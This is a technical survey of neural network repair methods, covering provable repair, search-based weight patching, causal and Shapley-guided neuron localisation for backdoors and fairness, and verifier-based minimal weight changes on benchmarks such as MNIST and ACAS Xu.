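# Neural network repair in software engineering and formal verification

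## What it means to repair a trained network

When a trained neural network gives wrong or unsafe outputs, neural network repair changes part of it so that it meets a stated requirement. The requirement, called a specification, is a set of inputs and the outputs allowed for them. Some methods search for better weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and test the result. Others, called provable repair, come with a mathematical proof that the new network satisfies the specification. The field grew from 2019 onward in software engineering, programming languages and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Over the same years, machine-learning researchers built related methods called knowledge editors, which change chosen facts or answers in language models.

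For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, started with a small network that correctly read 96.5% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to about 20% on copies of those images with artificial fog. Anyone using such a network would want it to read the foggy digits correctly while still reading the clear ones.

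### The case against plain retraining

Sotoudeh and Thakur raise several objections to the obvious remedy, which is to add foggy images to the training data and train again. Training a modern image classifier can take days or weeks. The original data may be unavailable, for example because it consisted of private medical records or because a privacy rule required the company to delete it. Retraining can also change the network arbitrarily and introduce new errors. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of newly found faulty inputs, takes less computation and doesn't need the original data, but it raises the risk that the network loses what it learned from that data. Neither procedure proves anything. A network that succeeds on a sample of foggy images may still fail at the fog densities in between, and if training fails, other settings might have worked.

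The paper's measurements support some of the objections to fine-tuning. On a network for aircraft collision avoidance, fine-tuning ran for 1,000 passes over the repair data, which took 78 minutes, and never got all of them right. Errors on the repair points rose from 3 to 181, and the network got 650 of 5,466 other points wrong that it had previously handled correctly. Results on digit recognition were more mixed. With the largest repair set, one learning rate (the size of each training step) lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 percentage points. A rate one-fifth as large lowered it by 3.2 points and raised accuracy on foggy digits by 60 points, more than the paper's own provable method did. The paper, which proposes that method as a rival to fine-tuning, reports only a small manual search for good fine-tuning settings. Fine-tuning can evidently do well on average with the right settings,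 but it still offers no guarantee.

Repairing a trained network means changing the network itself, not the program that built or trained it. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and excludes AutoTrainer, a tool for debugging training code, because it belongs to program repair. The paper's term, "model fixing", is broader than provable repair, since a method only has to try to correct a given set of mispredictions. It covers retraining on better data as well as direct changes to layers or single neurons.

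### Why the function has flat pieces

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases) and applies an activation function σ:

v⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾v⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

Most of the repair literature deals with one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit with a positive input is active and outputs that input unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero. Below, θ is all the weights and biases, and N(x; θ) is the network's output on input x.

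Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, work through a network small enough to check by hand, with one input x, three ReLU units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 2), h₃ = ReLU(0.5x)

y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

For negative x only h₁ is active, and y = −0.5x − 0.5. Between 0 and 2 only h₃ is active, and y = 0.5x − 0.5. Above 2 both h₂ and h₃ are active, their slopes cancel, and y stays at 0.5. The graph has three straight pieces that meet at x = 0 and x = 2. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way. A linear region is a part of the input space where the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

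With more inputs, the regions become polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, such as polygons and cubes. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite an expected count on the order of mⁿ regions for a network with m units over an n-dimensional polytope. In the worst case, the number of regions is exponential in the size of the network.

### The general problem

In its most common form, repair is an optimisation problem:

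minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to N(x; θ′) ∈ Q for all x ∈ P

Here θ holds the old parameters and θ′ the new ones, P is the set of inputs to repair, and Q is the set of allowed outputs. The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, such as the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm) or the largest single change (ℓ∞). Linear inequalities usually define Q. For example, the network classifies an image as a 7 if the score for 7 exceeds every other score, which is a set of linear inequalities. A full specification can combine many such pairs of P and Q.

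The task is called point repair if P is a finite list of inputs, and polytope repair if P contains all of the infinitely many inputs in a polytope. For the foggy digits, a point specification lists particular foggy images, while a polytope specification can cover the whole line from a clear image to its foggy copy, including every density of fog in between.

The one-input network shows how the two differ. Suppose its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5, where it is now 0.25 and −0.25. Tao and colleagues change the x-to-h₁ weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2, which makes the two outputs 0.1 and −0.1. Both points lie in one linear region, so the output follows a straight line between them and stays within bounds. Suppose the output must also stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the endpoints gives about 0.35 and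 0.4 there, both within bounds, but at x = 2, where two linear regions meet, the output is 0.532. Polytope repair must account for such corners or control the output between the endpoints by other means.

Repairing a network is harder than checking it, in a precise sense. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes properties of networks as logical sentences. Repair is then the problem of deciding whether there are weights for which the output is allowed for all inputs in P. When the weights are unknown as well as the input, each layer multiplies one unknown by another, rather than an unknown by a constant. Wurm proves that this makes a large difference even for networks with no activation function. The standard verification questions about these networks can be solved in polynomial time if the weights are fixed, but with uncertain weights, verification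 becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Repair adds the requirement "for all inputs", which naturally places it one level higher in complexity.

Practical repair methods restrict what can change. If the inputs are fixed points and only one layer's weights can change, no two unknown weights are multiplied together. Tao and colleagues point out that even this restricted problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

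*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this formulation, minimising the summed absolute changes to weights and biases under constraints that provide the guarantee. Methods without proofs often set a looser goal. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), a repair succeeds if the measured violation rate falls below a threshold and accuracy on clean data drops by no more than a set tolerance.

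### Solvers and verifiers

Linear programming is one of three kinds of tool that repair methods borrow. A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimizing a linear objective under linear constraints that must all hold. An LP solver finds the optimum in polynomial time or shows that no solution exists. One provable repair method from 2021 is fast because it turns repair into a linear program.

A linear program cannot directly encode a ReLU, because the unit can be either active or inactive. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a formula that mixes arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not" has a solution. It tries cases and backtracks, and n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs and split into cases only where necessary. They tested Reluplex and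 four general SMT solvers on eight simple queries on networks with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two of the general solvers answered two queries each within four hours, and the other two answered none.

Reluplex is an early verifier, a program that takes a network and a specification and, without changing the network, looks for either a proof that the specification holds or an input that violates it. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a verifier may run out of time before finding either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition that awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The competition's benchmarks range from networks with a few hundred parameters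 to an image classifier with 138 million.

A verifier is sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A repair method is sound if every network it returns as repaired satisfies the specification, and complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists. Few repair methods are complete. For example, the earlier one-input network might be required to output at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. No straight line meets all three requirements, so a method that keeps the three points in one linear region must fail, although Tao and colleagues find a repair by letting the regions move.

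Soundness is also limited in practice because many proofs assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that the numerical details of execution can determine whether a point very close to a property's boundary is a counterexample. A provable repair has the same weakness if it places outputs exactly on the boundary, and minimising the weight change tends to push them there, as the 0.1 and −0.1 above illustrate.

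### How to judge a repair

Efficacy is the share of the repair specification that the repaired network satisfies. A sound provable method has an efficacy of 100% whenever it returns a network. The other two common measures compare accuracy before and after repair on inputs outside the specification. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs, such as clear digits after a repair for fog. Generalization is the accuracy gained on inputs similar to those in the repair set, such as other foggy digits.

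Efficacy alone is weak evidence of a good repair. Tao and colleagues built a lookup table that stores the faulty inputs with their correct labels and overrides the network whenever one of them appears. The table takes under a second to set up and has full efficacy and no drawdown, but it has zero generalization, so the network still fails on foggy digits that aren't in the table.

Drawdown can also hide damage because it is a net figure. A repair that breaks a hundred correct answers and fixes a hundred others has a drawdown of zero. You et al. therefore also measure backward compatibility, using the probability that the new network is wrong on an input that the old one got right. Their example is a doctor who knows where a diagnostic system tends to err and still relies on that experience after an update has moved the errors elsewhere.

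Minimality is the measure most easily misread. A minimal repair has the smallest weight change, in a chosen norm and among a stated class of changes, such as those to a single layer. Researchers use it as a proxy for low drawdown, but it measures change in weights, not behaviour. In the first repair of the one-input network, the new output bias raises the output by 0.3 at every positive x, although the specification concerned only two negative inputs. A different repair leaves the output bias alone, sets the weight into h₁ to −0.4 and gives h₁ a bias of 0.6. It produces the same outputs at the two specified points and agrees with the original network for every x above 1.5. Yet its changes add up to 1.2, against 0.9 for the first repair, so the first repair is smaller in the ℓ₁ norm even though it disturbs more of the function.

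### The recurring test networks

The same few networks appear throughout this literature. The sizes below for SqueezeNet and ACAS Xu come from Sotoudeh and Thakur, and the rest come from Tao and colleagues.

| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (each of 45 networks) | Advisories for avoiding aircraft collisions | about 13,000 |
| MNIST 3×100 | Handwritten digits | 89,610 |
| MNIST 9×100 | Handwritten digits | 150,210 |
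| SqueezeNet, cut to nine classes | Photographs from ImageNet | 727,626 |
| ResNet152 | Photographs from ImageNet | 60.2 million |
| VGG19 | Photographs from ImageNet | 143.7 million |

The names of the MNIST networks give the number of layers and the width of the hidden layers. These networks take the 784 pixels of an image as input and have ten outputs, one per digit. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the usual faults are errors on pictures that look ordinary but that most classifiers get wrong. SqueezeNet correctly classified 93.6% of standard images from its nine classes, but only 18.6% of a set of these harder pictures.

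ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware, and explored replacing it with 45 small networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft). It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

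Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Property φ₈ applies when the two aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advisory was "weak left". The network should then either repeat that advice or report no conflict. After about eleven hours, Reluplex found an input on which network N₂,₉ did neither. This confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that simulations had already shown, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. N₂,₉ and φ₈ have since become a standard test case for repair. The networks also remain a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, where each query now has a limit of 116 seconds.

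## Searching for better weights without a proof, 2019 to 2026

Software engineers already had tools that automatically fix bugs in ordinary programs, and in 2019 some engineers began adapting these tools to neural networks. The closest precedent was generate-and-validate repair, which starts from a program and a set of tests, some of which fail. The tool first looks for the code most likely to be responsible for the failures, a step called fault localisation. It assumes that faulty code is more closely associated with failing tests than with passing ones. It then generates candidate patches, runs the tests on each and keeps those that do best.

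Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this procedure to image classifiers with a tool called Arachne. Misclassified images are the failing tests, correctly classified images are the passing tests, and a patch is a list of new values for a few weights. Patches are easier to score for networks than for ordinary programs. GenProg, which repairs ordinary programs, counts failed tests, so a patch that almost works scores no better than a useless one. A network also has a loss, the measure of error that training minimises, which can fall as an output approaches the right answer, before the predicted class changes.

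The analogy is weaker for faults themselves. A programmer puts a bug in a particular place in the code, but every trained network gets some inputs wrong, and the errors need not come from any single weight. Sohn and colleagues use the word "fault" only for convenience. Fault localisation in a network means choosing weights or neurons to change because they contribute most to the errors, and more than one choice may work.

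### How Arachne picks weights and changes them

The 2019 version of Arachne considers only the weights that feed the output layer. Changes in earlier layers pass through more of the network, so they would probably disturb more correct answers. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from unit i of the second-to-last layer, whose output is oᵢ, to output unit j. Arachne gives each weight two scores, both computed on the failing inputs:

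gradient: ∂L/∂wᵢⱼ

forward impact: oᵢwᵢⱼ

The gradient measures how strongly the loss L responds to a small change in the weight. The forward impact measures how much the weight currently contributes to the output unit. A weight close to zero has almost no forward impact, even if changing it would reduce the loss quickly.

Arachne first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing input. From these it selects the Pareto front, the weights that no other weight beats on both scores. If three weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), the first two stay and the third is dropped because the second beats it on both. With five failing inputs, about five weights usually remained.

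New values for these weights come from particle swarm optimisation, a search method loosely modelled on flocks of birds. Each particle is one candidate patch, written as a vector x with one number per selected weight, so five weights give a point in five-dimensional space. Arachne starts 100 particles at random positions, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the output layer's existing weights. To score a particle, it puts the particle's numbers into the network and runs the failing and passing images. Every particle then moves:

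v ← χ[v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)]

x ← x + v

Here v is the particle's velocity, p is the best position it has found, and g is the best position any particle has found. The random multipliers r₁ and r₂ vary how strongly p and g attract the particle, and the constant χ, about 0.73 with Arachne's settings, keeps the velocities from growing without limit. The search ends after 100 rounds, or sooner if ten rounds in a row bring no improvement.

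### Trading corrections against preserved answers

The search is only as good as its score, or fitness function. The 2019 formula is:

fitness = (N_patched + 1)/(L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1)/(L_pos + 1)

N_patched counts the failing inputs that the patch corrects, and N_intact counts the passing inputs that stay correct. L_neg and L_pos are the losses on the failing and passing inputs, respectively. A patch can score higher by correcting errors, preserving correct answers or lowering either loss.

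Sohn and colleagues replaced this formula in their later version of Arachne, where each correctly classified input scores 1 and each misclassified input scores 1/(loss + 1), which is less than 1. Fitness is the total for the passing inputs plus α times the total for the failing inputs, so a larger α favours correcting the failing inputs.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. A network has 5 failing and 200 passing images. Patch A corrects two failing images and breaks nothing. Patch B corrects all five but breaks four passing ones. Before patching, each failing image has a loss of 2. Under A, the three images that still fail each have a loss of 1.5, and the two corrected images each have a loss of 0.25. Under B, the five corrected images each have a loss of 0.1, and the four broken images each have a loss of 1. All other images have a loss of 0.05, and L_neg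 and L_pos are averages.

| Invented candidate | Corrected (of 5) | Preserved (of 200) | 2019 fitness | Later fitness, α = 1 | Later fitness, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 200 | 191.8 | 201.7 | 216.7 |
| Patch A | 2 | 200 | 192.9 | 203.2 | 232.0 |
| Patch B | 5 | 196 | 189.7 | 203.0 | 248.0 |

The 2019 formula ranks B below leaving the network alone, because the 200 passing images far outweigh the five failing ones. With 500 failing images and the same 200 passing ones, the failing images would carry more weight. The later formula makes the preference explicit through α, ranking A higher if α is below about 1.1 and B higher if it is above. Which patch is better depends on how bad the original errors are compared with the new ones, which an engineer has to decide.

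### From particle swarms to differential evolution

Later papers differ on which search algorithm Arachne uses because the algorithm changed. The 2019 preprint uses particle swarms. The journal article, *Arachne*, names differential evolution in its abstract, and the revised preprint (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019, revised in 2022) gives the details. Like a particle swarm, differential evolution keeps a population of candidate vectors, but they have no velocities. To try to improve a candidate, it picks three others at random and computes x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃), where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. It applies the result to some of the candidate's weights and keeps the new version if its fitness is at least as high as the old one's.

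The revision also changed fault localisation. Candidate weights can now come from any layer, and Arachne divides each score on the failing inputs by one plus the corresponding score on passing inputs. This favours weights that matter for the errors but not for the correct answers. To test the ranking, Sohn and colleagues added noise to one weight until at least 0.1% of the test answers changed, then checked how high Arachne ranked that weight. The ranking scored above 0.99 on all three image collections, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real errors usually involve many weights, so this test was easier than actual repair.

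Those collections, also used in the 2019 experiments, were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). In one 2019 experiment, Arachne targeted cats that a deliberately under-trained CIFAR-10 network mistook for dogs. Its patches made this error 27.5% rarer on training images and 21.3% rarer on test images. Across all classes, they fixed 106 errors on test images on average but introduced 98. Retraining on the same few images fixed 549 and introduced 452. Arachne introduced far fewer errors, but its net gain was only 8 images, compared with 97 for retraining.

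In another 2019 experiment, Sohn and colleagues tried to repair 20 errors in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network one after another, checking each patch against 200 images that the network already classified correctly. Fifteen attempts succeeded, and none of these caused errors on those 200 images. But accuracy fell from 100% to 98.9% on the training images and from 72.3% to 70% on held-out ones, because the patches had damaged the network's performance on images outside the check.

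The revised version scores patches on all the correctly classified images available, not just 200. When Sohn and colleagues gave it a random tenth of a network's errors, it corrected only 9% to 13% of them. It broke 0.7% of the correct answers on Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB. For CIFAR-10, the article reports 0.3% in its text but 3.1% in its table. The table's figure fits the reported net loss of about 14 correct answers.

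Single types of error were easier to correct. Across five classifiers, with three frequent error types each, Arachne corrected 61.3% of errors on images that the search had not used. Apricot, which repairs networks through repeated training, corrected 10.2%. Sohn and colleagues shortened Apricot's training to save time and ran it once per error type, compared with 30 runs for Arachne. These differences may explain part of the gap.

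Even the targeted repairs could greatly reduce accuracy on other inputs. With α at its default of 10, the repair for cats mistaken for dogs raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy on dogs by 37. Much of the gain, then, came from labelling more animals as cats. With α at 1, both changes were around 5 points. Arachne also raised a face classifier's accuracy on women from 86.8% to 88.8%, and it reduced the most common error of a network that classifies the sentiment of tweets about airlines.

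### Using training history to avoid regressions

When an update to a network breaks an answer that was previously correct, engineers call it a regression, and in safety-critical work each regression may need investigation. In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent regressions by looking at how the network had changed during training.

Their tool, NeuRecover, compares the final network with a saved copy from one training pass earlier. Some inputs were right then and are wrong now (regressed data), and others were wrong then and are right now (improved data). For each group, the tool lists the weights with the largest gradients, B, and those with the largest forward impacts, F. It also lists the weights that changed most between the two copies, W_diff. It then selects:

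(B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W_diff) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

NeuRecover selects weights that changed a lot during training and strongly affect the regressed data, but excludes any that strongly affect the improved data. The aim is to undo harmful training changes without touching helpful ones. It applies this rule to all fully connected layers and then runs a particle swarm. The swarm's fitness function uses the proportions of inputs corrected and preserved instead of the counts, which removes the dependence on set sizes in Arachne's 2019 formula. The score includes the passing inputs with the largest errors, because they lie closest to the boundary between right and wrong outputs.

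Tokui and colleagues tested three network designs on the same three image collections. For the largest design on CIFAR-10, NeuRecover broke 8.8% of correct answers and Arachne broke 38.2%. When they put Arachne's fitness function back into NeuRecover, the share of broken answers on that network rose to 34.7%, so most of the improvement may come from the new fitness function rather than the training history. They reimplemented Arachne from the 2019 preprint, so the comparison doesn't cover the journal version, which uses passing inputs when selecting weights.

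NeuRecover breaks few correct answers, largely because it changes little. On a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, it corrected 4.6% of the cats mistaken for dogs and broke 0.5% of all correct answers. Arachne corrected 33.2% and broke 3.7%, while retraining corrected 17.3% and broke 4.9%. When the goal was to fix errors of any kind, retraining raised overall accuracy in all nine combinations of network design and dataset, and NeuRecover lowered it in seven. NeuRecover is therefore a reasonable choice only if a new error does much more harm than an old one. Practitioners from more than ten companies told Tokui and colleagues that errors do differ in this way, for example when a system misreads a stop sign.

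### Finding the neurons to change

Gradients show how a small change in a weight would affect the loss, but not what would happen if a neuron behaved quite differently. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, measured this with interventions. Their tool, CARE, holds one hidden neuron's output at a value β, runs many sampled inputs through the network and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

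causal attribution = E[y | do(x = β)]

The notation do(x = β) means that the experimenter sets the neuron's output x to β, regardless of its inputs. For a backdoor, y is the score of the attacker's chosen class. For fairness, y is the difference between the network's scores for two people who differ only in, say, gender. CARE ranks all hidden neurons, selects the top 10% and searches over their weights with a particle swarm. The search minimises (1 − α) × (rate of unwanted behaviour) + α × (1 − accuracy), so here a larger α makes accuracy count for more.

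SHARPEN, the tool in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, uses Shapley values to assign responsibility to neurons. In cooperative game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to a team's payoff by joining, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. SHARPEN treats neurons as the players and the network's output as the payoff. Calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, an approximation that needs one backward pass through the network. It computes the values for a clean network and a faulty one, finds the layers where the values differ most on average, and selects the neurons with the largest differences in those layers.

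Requiring a clean network is a serious limitation when repairing backdoors. In the main worked example, the clean network is the model before the attack. Anyone who still has that model could use it instead of repairing the attacked one, and the people most in need of repair probably don't have it.

SHARPEN searches for new weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best of them. CMA-ES also learns which weights should move together. SHARPEN's objective adds up penalties for remaining violations, lost accuracy, internal activations that differ from those on clean inputs, and large weight changes.

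CARE and SHARPEN both tested whether localisation matters. On three backdoored networks, CARE cut the attack's success by 99.5% on average. The same search cut it by 6.4% with randomly chosen neurons, and by 36.2% when it could change every weight in the same amount of time. SHARPEN cut one attack's success by 99.1% with its chosen neurons and by 0.5% with random ones. The choice of optimiser mattered less. With a different search method in place of CMA-ES, SHARPEN removed more unfairness (87% instead of 78%) but lost more accuracy (3.0% instead of 1.8%).

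### Backdoors, adversarial inputs and unfairness

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants through poisoned training data. The network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square, and then gives the attacker's chosen answer. CARE reduced the attacks' success rate from above 98% to about 1% or less on three image networks, while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they reconstructed it from the network. They measured the success rate with this reconstruction, so the result doesn't directly show how the repaired networks respond to the real trigger.

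SHARPEN's developers tried three kinds of trigger on three networks. On the two smaller networks, every attack's success fell by 98% or more. SHARPEN did less well on the largest, VGG16 on ten ImageNet classes, where a faint watermark that had worked on 99.8% of images still worked on about 13% after repair, and removing a pixel-patch trigger lowered the network's accuracy by 11.3%. In the same VGG16 tests, CARE reduced no attack's success by more than 2% and ran for about 11 hours, whereas SHARPEN took three minutes. SHARPEN's developers ran this comparison with a rival method themselves, which is a common weakness in this literature. By contrast, You and colleagues tested sixteen methods under a single protocol.

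Adversarial inputs contain small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. SHARPEN reduced their success by 95% on one network and 99.8% on another, with accuracy losses below 1%. The developers collected successful adversarial inputs, used some for the repair and kept the rest for testing. The test therefore measures resistance to attacks collected before the repair. An attacker could compute new ones against the repaired weights, and those would be harder to resist.

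Sun and colleagues measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the probability of a favourable prediction, using data about income, credit and bank customers. Across six cases, CARE narrowed the gap by 61.9% on average and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, but three of the six repaired networks missed the target of a gap no larger than 1 point. The search needs an accuracy term because a network that gives everyone the same answer has no gap but is useless. When the search adjusted randomly chosen neurons, it closed the racial gap in income predictions almost completely, but accuracy fell by 14 points. SHARPEN reduced its own measure of unfairness by 78% on average over five cases. The next-best method, which freezes the outputs of suspect neurons, reduced it by 68% and lost about twice as much accuracy.

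### What a search can and cannot establish

Search is attractive mainly because the fitness function can be anything a computer can measure. A gap between two groups, for example, is a property of many predictions taken together, so it is hard to express as a list of inputs and allowed outputs, but a search only needs to measure it. Search also doesn't require ReLUs or any other particular activation function, because it only runs the network and scores the results. The localisation step can be more restrictive, since Arachne's needs gradients and SHARPEN's needs a backward pass. SHARPEN's developers say its current limit is the computation needed to estimate Shapley values in very large models. They leave language models, which other neuron-level methods have begun to repair, to future work.

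Without a proof, a good score covers only the inputs used to compute it. In CARE's experiments on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 inputs on which network N₂,₉ violated property φ₈, the standard test case. After repair, 65 of them (0.65%) still violated it. The repair succeeded by CARE's definition because the violation rate was below a chosen threshold, but the property is still false by the definition that verifiers use. On network N₃,₃, with a different property, no violations remained among 10,000 inputs. If those were independent samples that the search had never used, the true violation rate for inputs drawn in the same way would be below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but there could still be a violation somewhere in the region, which contains infinitely many inputs.

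Sun and colleagues also ran Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable method on the same networks. On average, it removed 97.4% of the sampled violations, while CARE removed 99.6%. The provable method caused less damage elsewhere (0.01%, compared with 0.15% for CARE). It can fall short of 100% because its proof covers only the specification it was given, and the test inputs came from CARE's own sample. Search can therefore do as well or better on inputs outside the proof.

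A search also doesn't guarantee that its repair is the best available. Particle swarms, differential evolution and CMA-ES all return the best candidate they evaluated, with no bound on how much better another might be. Arachne corrected no errors for five of the 30 most frequent error types on GTSRB. These failures could mean that no change to the selected weights would have worked, or that a longer search or different weights were needed, and the search gives no way to tell which.

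## Finding the smallest weight change with a verifier, 2020 to 2021

When a search over weights fails, a suitable change may still exist. A verifier can settle the question because it can either find a solution or prove that none exists. Verifiers normally take a fixed network and search for an input that breaks a rule. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead fixed the inputs and searched for changes to the weights. They wanted the smallest change that corrects every input on a list, assuming that a small change is less likely to disturb the network's other answers.

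### Weight changes as the unknowns

The verifier checks whether any weight change of size δ or less corrects all the listed inputs. The next check uses a smaller δ if the verifier finds such a change, and a larger δ if it proves that none exists. Each answer halves the range in which the minimum can lie. With a sound and complete verifier, this search finds the smallest change to within a chosen tolerance.

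Goldberger and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a network that has two inputs, two ReLU units and two output scores:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = h₂ − h₁

On the input (3, 4), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so the scores are −2 and 2 and the network chooses class 2. Suppose the right answer is class 1. If every weight could change, y₁ would contain products such as (1 + w₅) × ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₂ − 5), in which both factors are unknown. Verifiers for ReLU networks rely on linear arithmetic, so the method changes only one layer. Let w₁ and w₂ be the changes to the weights into h₁, and w₃ and w₄ the changes to the weights into h₂. Then:

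h₁ = ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₂)) = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₂ − 5)

h₂ = ReLU(3(2 + w₃) + 4(−1 + w₄)) = ReLU(3w₃ + 4w₄ + 2)

These formulas describe a new network whose inputs are the four weight changes. The old input values, 3 and 4, are its weights, and −5 and 2 are its biases. An ordinary verifier can search for values of w₁ to w₄ between −δ and δ that make y₁ ≥ y₂.

The case splits come from the two ReLUs. Whether each one is on or off depends on the unknown weight changes, so there are four cases, and within each case all the conditions are linear. The table gives the smallest δ that works in each case, first if a tie counts as success, as in the paper's encoding, and then if y₁ must exceed y₂ by at least 0.1.

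| h₁ | h₂ | Smallest δ, ties allowed | Smallest δ, margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.286 | impossible |
| off | on | 0.286 | impossible |
| on | off | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| on | on | 0.714 | 0.721 |

With ties allowed, the minimum is 2/7, or about 0.286. Lowering both weights into h₂ by that amount turns h₂ off and leaves both scores at zero, so the two classes tie. For class 1 to score higher than class 2, h₁ must turn on, which takes a change two and a half times as large. A binary search for that change between 0 and 1 would try 0.5 (too small), 0.75 (large enough) and 0.625 (too small), and would locate the minimum to within 0.001 after ten queries.

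Each additional input adds another copy of the network to the query, and all the copies share the same weight changes. For example, changing the first layer of an ACAS Xu network to correct three inputs would require a query with 900 ReLUs, instead of 300 for one input.

Changing only the output layer avoids this growth. The values entering that layer are then fixed, and no ReLU follows it, so a linear program can find the smallest change in the ℓ∞ norm. However, this change may be much larger than the one needed in another layer. In the example, producing a tie takes a change of 1 in the output layer, compared with 0.286 in the first layer.

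### Removing watermarks from a digit classifier

Goldberger and colleagues first tested the method on watermarks. A watermark is a secret image that a network's owner trains the network to label oddly, so that the owner can later recognise a stolen copy. Removing a watermark is the same mathematical problem as correcting an error, because both require a new label for a chosen input. The size of the smallest change that removes a watermark also measures how well it would survive if someone altered the network.

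The network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 150 units and ten outputs, and carried 100 watermarks. Goldberger and colleagues changed only the 1,500 weights into the output layer. They used Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, for the ℓ∞ norm and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, for the ℓ₁ norm. The accuracies below are averages over many choices of watermarks.

| Watermarks removed | Accuracy after smallest ℓ∞ change | Accuracy after smallest ℓ₁ change |
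|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | 71% | 86% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | not tested |
| 100 | 5% | not tested |

Every change in the table is the smallest possible in its norm, yet changing the label of a single image could reduce accuracy by ten percentage points. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest single change, so the solver can alter nearly all the weights by that amount without increasing the norm. In the example the paper plots, the smallest ℓ₁ change altered only one weight, by about 35. Such changes usually reduced accuracy less, but in the worst case removing one watermark lowered it to 56%. Watermarks may also be harder to remove than ordinary errors, since the network was deliberately trained on them.

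The paper gives no running times for these tests, but the ℓ₁ version became too slow beyond five watermarks. Goldberger and colleagues blamed the absolute values in the ℓ₁ norm, which they believed ruled out a linear program. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that a linear program can in fact minimise the ℓ₁ norm if it has extra variables. Each |w| becomes a variable t with −t ≤ w ≤ t, and the program minimises the sum of the t's. The ℓ₁ norm was therefore not the obstacle, but the problem still involves a choice among nine labels, because an image may receive any label except its current one.

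### Three rounds on a collision-avoidance network

To repair a whole region rather than a list of points, Goldberger and colleagues combined their method with ordinary verification in a loop:

1. Start with one input that violates the property.
2. Find the smallest change to the original network that corrects every input on the list.
3. Use a verifier to check the changed network over the whole region.
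4. If the verifier finds another violation, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, but if it does, the final change is the smallest change to the chosen layer that repairs the whole region. Any change that repairs the region must also correct the listed points, and no smaller change to that layer corrects all of them.

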